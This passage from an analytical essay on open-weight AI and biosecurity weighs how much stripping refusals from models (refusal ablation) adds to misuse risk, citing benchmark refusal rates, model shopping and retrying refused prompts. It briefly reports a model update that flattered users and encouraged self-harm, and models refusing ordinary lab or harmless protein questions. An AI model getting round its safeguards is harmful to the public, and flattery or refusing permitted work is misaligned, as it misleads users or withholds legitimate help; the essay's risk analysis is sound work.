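The expanded test did compare an ordinary model with its stripped version. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score fell from 97 to about 3 after refusal ablation, according to a Turkish news report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*. When FAR.AI ablated the same model, its WMDP-Bio accuracy hardly changed, so a model's safety score can fall sharply while its measured knowledge of biology stays about the same. Neither result shows whether a person would accomplish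 more with the stripped version.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared what people achieved on the same tasks with an ordinary model and with a stripped version of it. Gopal and colleagues came closest, but their participants used both versions at once. Carleo and colleagues compared ordinary and ablated models on finished computer programs, with no human users.

A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and the ordinary model, and one with the internet and the ablated model. The difference between the first two groups would be the uplift from the model as released, and the difference between the last two would be the further uplift from removing its refusals. If 20% of people succeeded with only the internet, 30% with the ordinary model and 32% with the ablated one, most of the benefit would come from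 the model as released. If the figures were 20%, 20% and 32%, all of it would come from removing the refusals.

The same people could also use both models, but they would learn from the first attempt. The researchers would have to give them different tasks of similar difficulty and vary which model came first, much as Zhang and colleagues alternated conditions for their ten non-scientists.

Choosing the tasks is the hardest problem. An ordinary model will usually help with harmless laboratory work, so ablation would make little difference to the result. Tasks that provoke refusals may be too dangerous to give to volunteers. Researchers could instead train a model to refuse a harmless subject, then ablate that refusal. Labunets has trained a small model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, which suggests that this is technically possible. People could then work on the harmless subject with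 both versions. The experiment would show how refusals affect people's success in general, although artificial refusals might be easier or harder to get around than real ones.

Cost is another obstacle. If 6.6% of people succeeded with the ordinary model, as in the internet group of the laboratory trial, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each of the two model groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than three times as many per group as Hong and colleagues had. Written tasks would be much cheaper and could include questions that ordinary models refuse, if vetted experts kept the answers confidential. But they wouldn't show how much of any difference would remain in a laboratory.

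## When does willingness alone matter for misuse?

Until someone measures how much more people achieve with a model after its refusals are removed, the best substitute is to identify the conditions necessary for the removal to matter and check each against the existing evidence.

### Four conditions

Removing refusals gives a person information that changes what they can do only if all of these hold:

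1. The model knows something correct and useful for the person's purpose.
2. Its refusals were keeping that knowledge from the person.
3. The person could not easily have got it elsewhere.
4. Lack of information was a real obstacle.

Suppose someone's experiment keeps failing and a single fact would fix it. Removing the model's refusals changes the result only if the model can supply that fact, the original version would refuse to, and the person lacks nothing else and has no other easy source for it. If the model can't supply the fact, the uncensored version will answer anyway, and the person may waste a week on a bad suggestion. If the model can supply it but treats the question as routine troubleshooting, the original version would have answered too. If the fact is in a standard textbook, the uncensored model saves the person about an hour. If the person already knows the fact but lacks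 the equipment or skill to act on it, the answer doesn't help.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and the degrees multiply. Suppose 100 questions come up in a project, and a model is able to answer 80% of them but refuses 30% of the ones it could answer. Half of the refused answers are hard to find elsewhere, and a quarter of those concern something that was holding the person up. Removing the refusals then supplies 100 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 3 answers that matter, but a test of willingness measures only the 30% refusal rate.

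### Weak and strong models, novices and biologists

Whether willingness alone matters depends on the user as well as the model. Suppose a project raises 100 questions, ranked from easiest to hardest. A weak model can answer the easiest 20 correctly, and a strong model the easiest 80. Each model has a willing version and a refusing version, which declines nine in ten questions at every level of difficulty. Without a model, a novice can find answers to the easiest 30 questions, and a trained biologist to the easiest 70. When a model gives them answers they couldn't have found themselves, the novice can put one in ten into practice, and the biologist nine in ten.

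| Model | New answers for the novice | Usable by the novice | New answers for the biologist | Usable by the biologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, willing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong, refusing | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Strong, willing | 50 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

Uncensoring the weak model helps neither the novice nor the biologist, because its correct answers are ones both could find anyway. It may even set the novice back, since the model will now also give wrong answers to the other 80 questions. Uncensoring the strong model gives the novice 45 more new answers and the biologist only 9 more, but the novice can use just one in ten, so the biologist ends up with more usable answers. If the novice could use one in four, the novice would gain more.

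This question is unsettled in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate about whether AI mainly makes malicious people with expertise more efficient or enables people with little knowledge. Developers have tended to worry first about people with less expertise. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons, but that it fell below the company's threshold for helping experts pursue new ones.

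"Novice" and "biologist" are also crude labels. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a possible attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trained biologist working alone with no budget might get less from a willing model than a novice in a well-funded group with a year to spare. Zhang wants developers to state which kind of attacker they have in mind before they test a model, because a score that is reassuring for one kind can be alarming for another.

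### The same edit on stronger models

If the same edit is applied to four successive releases that can answer the easiest 20, 40, 60 and 80 questions, and each refuses nine questions in ten before the edit and none after it, the novice gains 0, 9, 27 and 45 new answers. The edit's effect grows because each release can answer more questions than the last. FAR.AI's safety gap grew with model size partly for this reason.

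The example also shows why harmless results with weak models are a poor guide to strong ones. An uncensored model doesn't help the person until it provides more than they could find alone, and after that each improvement in the model helps them further. A researcher who tested only the first release would wrongly conclude that uncensoring is safe.

Removing refusals adds little, even to a strong model, if the model rarely refuses to begin with. If the strongest release refused only one question in ten, it would give the novice 45 of the 50 new answers as released, and the edit would add 5. The novice would end up with the same information, but nearly all of it would be due to the developer's decision to publish the model.

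The other is competition. The first willing model at each new level of ability matters most, because once it is in circulation, the person can easily consult it, and uncensoring a second model of the same strength adds little.

### How much do ordinary open models withhold?

The refusal tests *BioTIER* and *RefusalBench* give some idea of how much removing refusals could unlock. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote *BioTIER*'s prompts. Of its 398 risky prompts, 249 concern narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern research with both legitimate and harmful uses.

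A released model's refusal rate limits how many more risky prompts an edit can make it answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest, so even an edit that removed every refusal would increase the number it answered by only about 6%. The increase could reach 50% for GLM-5.2, which refused a third of the prompts, and 89% for the larger gpt-oss model, which refused nearly half.

A person can also try a different model when one refuses, which Marshall and colleagues call "model shopping". They ran every prompt ten times and counted a model as refusing a prompt if it declined at least seven times. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Uncensoring every other model in the study could therefore add at most 19 prompts to those DeepSeek-V3.1 already answered.

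That comparison probably understates what uncensoring can add. Because the test ignores accuracy, Marshall and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on access to information. DeepSeek-V3.1 may wrongly answer a question that a stronger model refuses but could answer correctly. The count also gives every prompt equal weight. Every model refused the same ten prompts, nine of which were about potential catastrophes, so the little information that refusals withhold may include the most dangerous.

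Weidener and colleagues designed *RefusalBench* to show what triggers a refusal. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the target: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. They also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for something harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. The table shows refusal rates for seven open-weight models.

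| Model | Harmless target | Tightly regulated target | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100.0% |

Llama and DeepSeek V3.2 refuse almost nothing, so removing their refusals would change little. GLM-5 and Nemotron refuse most openly harmful requests but few research requests about the same kinds of target. Removing refusals from these two would mostly help people who state a harmful purpose, since someone who can pass for a researcher already gets most of the answers. However, the openly harmful prompts also ask for different things, so posing as a researcher would not necessarily get everything they ask for.

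Kimi K2.6 is the exception. It refused nearly everything in *RefusalBench*, including work on harmless human proteins, but fewer than 30% of the risky prompts in *BioTIER*. The two groups used different prompts and set-ups, and neither group has explained the discrepancy. A single refusal rate cannot describe how much this model withholds.

A model's standing instruction can greatly change how often it refuses. Weidener and colleagues gave every model the same one, to be a helpful computational biology assistant. When they tried four other instructions on a smaller set of prompts, the refusal rates of three models from companies other than Anthropic varied by 27 to 87 percentage points. Those models had refused almost nothing in the main test, so the other instructions must mostly have raised their refusal rates. The low rates in the table may therefore partly reflect an instruction that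 encouraged models to help. But anyone who runs a downloaded model writes the instruction, so it is right to assume an encouraging one when estimating what an attacker could get.

Working biologists notice the difference between open and closed models. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026), Constantinides and Quick asked four unmodified open-weight models and two versions of Claude why a common way of removing human DNA from patient samples works, which is an ordinary question about laboratory methods. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 answered and scored 75%, while the open models scored between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. All of them were factually accurate and lost marks mainly for repeating doubtful claims from the literature.

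This test used a single question, as its authors say, and the specialist who wrote the question also graded the answers. The models could search the web, so the scores do not measure what they knew without searching. Still, this is a clear case of a strong open model that refuses nothing relevant, so an uncensored version would have given this user the same help.

On current evidence, removing refusals makes most open-weight models barely more useful for ordinary biology. It makes more difference for users who ask for the most sensitive material or are open about a harmful purpose, and for the models that refuse most, such as gpt-oss.

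### Use that nobody can watch

People who consider uncensored models a serious danger point to the lack of oversight as well as the number of answers an edit unlocks. A company that hosts a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Tse and colleagues note that once the weights are public, the developer cannot observe how people use the model or trace an incident to its source. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, describes a stripped model on private hardware as having "no account, no logging, no content filtering" and no provider able to withdraw it.

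This is equally true of an open-weight model with its refusals intact. The developer gives up oversight by publishing the weights, and uncensoring the model does not reduce oversight further. Privacy also makes intact refusals easier to get around, because the user can rephrase or repeat a question as often as they like without anyone noticing. If a model refuses a particular question 70% of the time, the chance that it refuses ten independent attempts in a row is only about 3%. Repeated attempts do not work on questions the model refuses every time, and removing refusals makes the most difference for those questions.

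An attack planned with a privately run model can still be detected, because a person usually has to buy things to act on biological advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes screening orders for synthetic DNA as a way to stop malicious people from obtaining what they need, and screening works whichever model they consulted. But a capable model might weaken this defence. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks relevant to biosecurity, including evading such screening. It recommends safeguards against that ability for all users, while allowing tiered access to some of the other skills tested.

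Hadley's other concern is encouragement, which falls outside the four conditions because it involves no missing information. A model that supplies no dangerous facts might still settle someone's doubts, correct a misunderstanding or take the plan seriously, and the effect could build over a long conversation. A model that refuses discourages the person instead. If Hadley is right, an uncensored model could raise the risk even when everything it says is available in a library.

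The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. Hadley reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those figures cover every kind of attack and at least 11 AI tools. They show that violent people use AI, but they don't show that AI encouraged them, that the models were uncensored, or that any of the plots involved biology. Encouragement also matters less in biology than in attacks that need only a knife or a car, because a determined person still has to do the laboratory work.

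### Releases that nobody can recall

A developer can correct a mistake with a closed model, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open-weight policy, says that open models have "no undo button". Casper and colleagues give the example of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

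This strengthens the case for caution because many of the relevant facts are uncertain at release. Somebody may later find a cleaner way to remove refusals, a better way to connect the model to laboratory software, or a use that nobody tested. A developer can respond to such discoveries as they happen if the model is closed, but has to account for all of them in advance when publishing an open one.

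One reply is that open models have been available for years without a biological disaster. This is evidence against very high estimates of the risk, so *Beyond the Binary* goes slightly too far in saying that the absence of catastrophic misuse is no evidence of safety. If open models caused a 50% chance of disaster each year, there would be only about a 13% chance of three years without one. But if the chance were 1% a year, three years would pass without a disaster 97% of the time. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether there is a small risk of a terrible event or no risk at all, and most of the record concerns models much weaker than today's.

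A better reply is that permanence matters only when the released model could do serious harm. Nobody needs to recall a model that contains less biological information than a textbook, even if it never refuses a request. Tse and colleagues build this into their recommendations. They would allow full release if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously retrained versions, a staged or restricted release if the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, and no release while a model crosses a line they consider unacceptable. Hadley similarly says that when a model is highly capable and its refusals can be removed, the proportionate response may be a controlled release or none.

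### Public sources, skill and materials

The relevant condition is that the person could not *easily* get the information elsewhere. Public information can meet this condition, because a fact in one of several million papers is not easy to find. The oldest objection, that the information is already public, still has real force in biology, where so much research appears in open journals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that information about biological weapons is accessible on the internet, but says that AI lets novices find it and apply it to their situation faster. Zhang and colleagues' results with novices support this for written questions.

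However, those novices were using ordinary models, so the objection partly holds. A novice does not need an uncensored model if an ordinary one will find and explain a public fact. The objection fails only for public information that is hard to find and that every good model available to the novice refuses to provide.

Sceptics also argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that equipment, regulated materials and complicated procedures still stop most novices. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), David Manheim, founder of a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, adds that few people want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the necessary biological expertise and resources.

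GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into stages: how many people have the intent and resources, how often they succeed technically, how often they succeed operationally, how likely an epidemic is to follow, and how many people would die. Suppose 100 groups try, 1% of them succeed technically, and 10% of those carry out an attack. The expected number of attacks is 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1. If better advice doubles the technical success rate and nothing else changes, the expected number doubles to 0.2.

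Shortages of skill and materials keep the total risk low, but information still matters unless those shortages alone cause the technical failures. If 99 of 100 groups fail because nobody in them can keep cells alive by hand, an extra paragraph of advice may not change the 1% success rate at all. The one large laboratory trial was too inconclusive to show how far advice can replace practice.

Another sceptical argument, which Hadley summarises from earlier work by Glazzard and colleagues, is that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that AI will make them more efficient without transforming what they do. Hadley agrees with most of this but points out that a model stripped of its refusals and run on private hardware is itself cheap, simple and adaptable. That is a good argument that terrorists will adopt uncensored models, but a weaker one that they will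 use them for biology. A biological weapon remains expensive and difficult to make even with such a model, so terrorists who prefer simple tools will probably ask for help with simple attacks.

### Should developers restrict open models for this reason?

If refusals can be removed, the only sure way to keep a model's dangerous knowledge from the public is to withhold the weights or leave the knowledge out of them. Withholding the weights has drawbacks, because open models let researchers study a model's internal workings, let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and let people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Much of the research described in earlier sections, including the discovery of the refusal direction, required access to weights. Hadley warns strongly about stripped models but still calls open models among the most valuable developments in the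 field.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions could also fail to achieve their aim. Gomes cites research that found only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. If rich countries stopped publishing weights, others would become more dependent on foreign companies or turn to unofficial channels that nobody oversees. Restriction would not fully protect refusals either, since researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model for under $0.20 through the company's own service for customising it.

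The evidence for this displacement comes from other settings, such as smuggled AI chips and employees who use chatbots their companies have banned. These cases show that people evade restrictions when they badly want a product, but not that a would-be attacker turned away from a strong model would find an equally strong one. An attacker who ends up with a weaker model is less dangerous. The customisation example also differs somewhat, because the company can watch what customers upload and shut the service down.

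Gomes's argument is more convincing for a country acting alone. If one government bans its companies from publishing strong models while companies elsewhere continue, the dangerous information remains available and the country loses the benefits. A restriction reduces the risk only if it covers every developer able to release a model of that strength, or at least delays the first such release.

Marshall and colleagues recommend leaving the small set of catastrophic topics out of training data and giving verified scientists access to the wider set of dual-use ones. Verified access works only for closed models, because a developer can check who uses a hosted model but not who uses a downloaded one. An open-weight developer who wants to follow the proposal has to leave the dual-use topics out of training data too, which withholds them from the scientists as well.

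The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 skilled general forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The specialists thought that if AI had enabled many non-experts to do advanced virology, the risk would be lower with two measures in place together: keeping the most advanced models closed and protected against jailbreaks, and compulsory screening of DNA orders. This is informed opinion about a hypothetical future, and because it covers the measures in combination, it cannot show how much closing the weights would achieve alone.

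### Disputes about facts and disputes about acceptable risk

Several of these disagreements are factual, and better studies could narrow them. Researchers can measure whether a strong open model correctly answers questions it would otherwise refuse, whether those answers beat what a person could find with a search engine or a more permissive model, and whether they help people get further in a laboratory. Whether uncensored models encourage violence is also a factual question, but harder to study. In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* made nine predictions about how such an attack might happen, worded so that events could prove them wrong. Making the predictions testable is useful, but nobody wants to wait for an attack to test them.

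Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone accepted that publishing a certain model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic by one in 100,000 and speed up medical research in dozens of poor countries. Some people would still publish it and others would not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that even for models too weak to be dangerous, whether the benefits outweigh the added risk depends partly on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues also consider a society's ability to withstand an attack, so a country with good disease surveillance might reasonably accept a model that a less prepared one would reject. But the model and any resulting epidemic would both spread to other countries.

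The burden of proof involves both kinds of dispute. Zhang points out that tests can show that a model is dangerous but can rarely show that it is safe. A developer who requires evidence of harm before withholding a model will therefore release most models, while one who requires evidence of safety before release will release few strong ones. Both developers can accept every result in the literature and still disagree about whether it is worse to withhold a model that would have done no harm or to release a harmful one that cannot be recalled.
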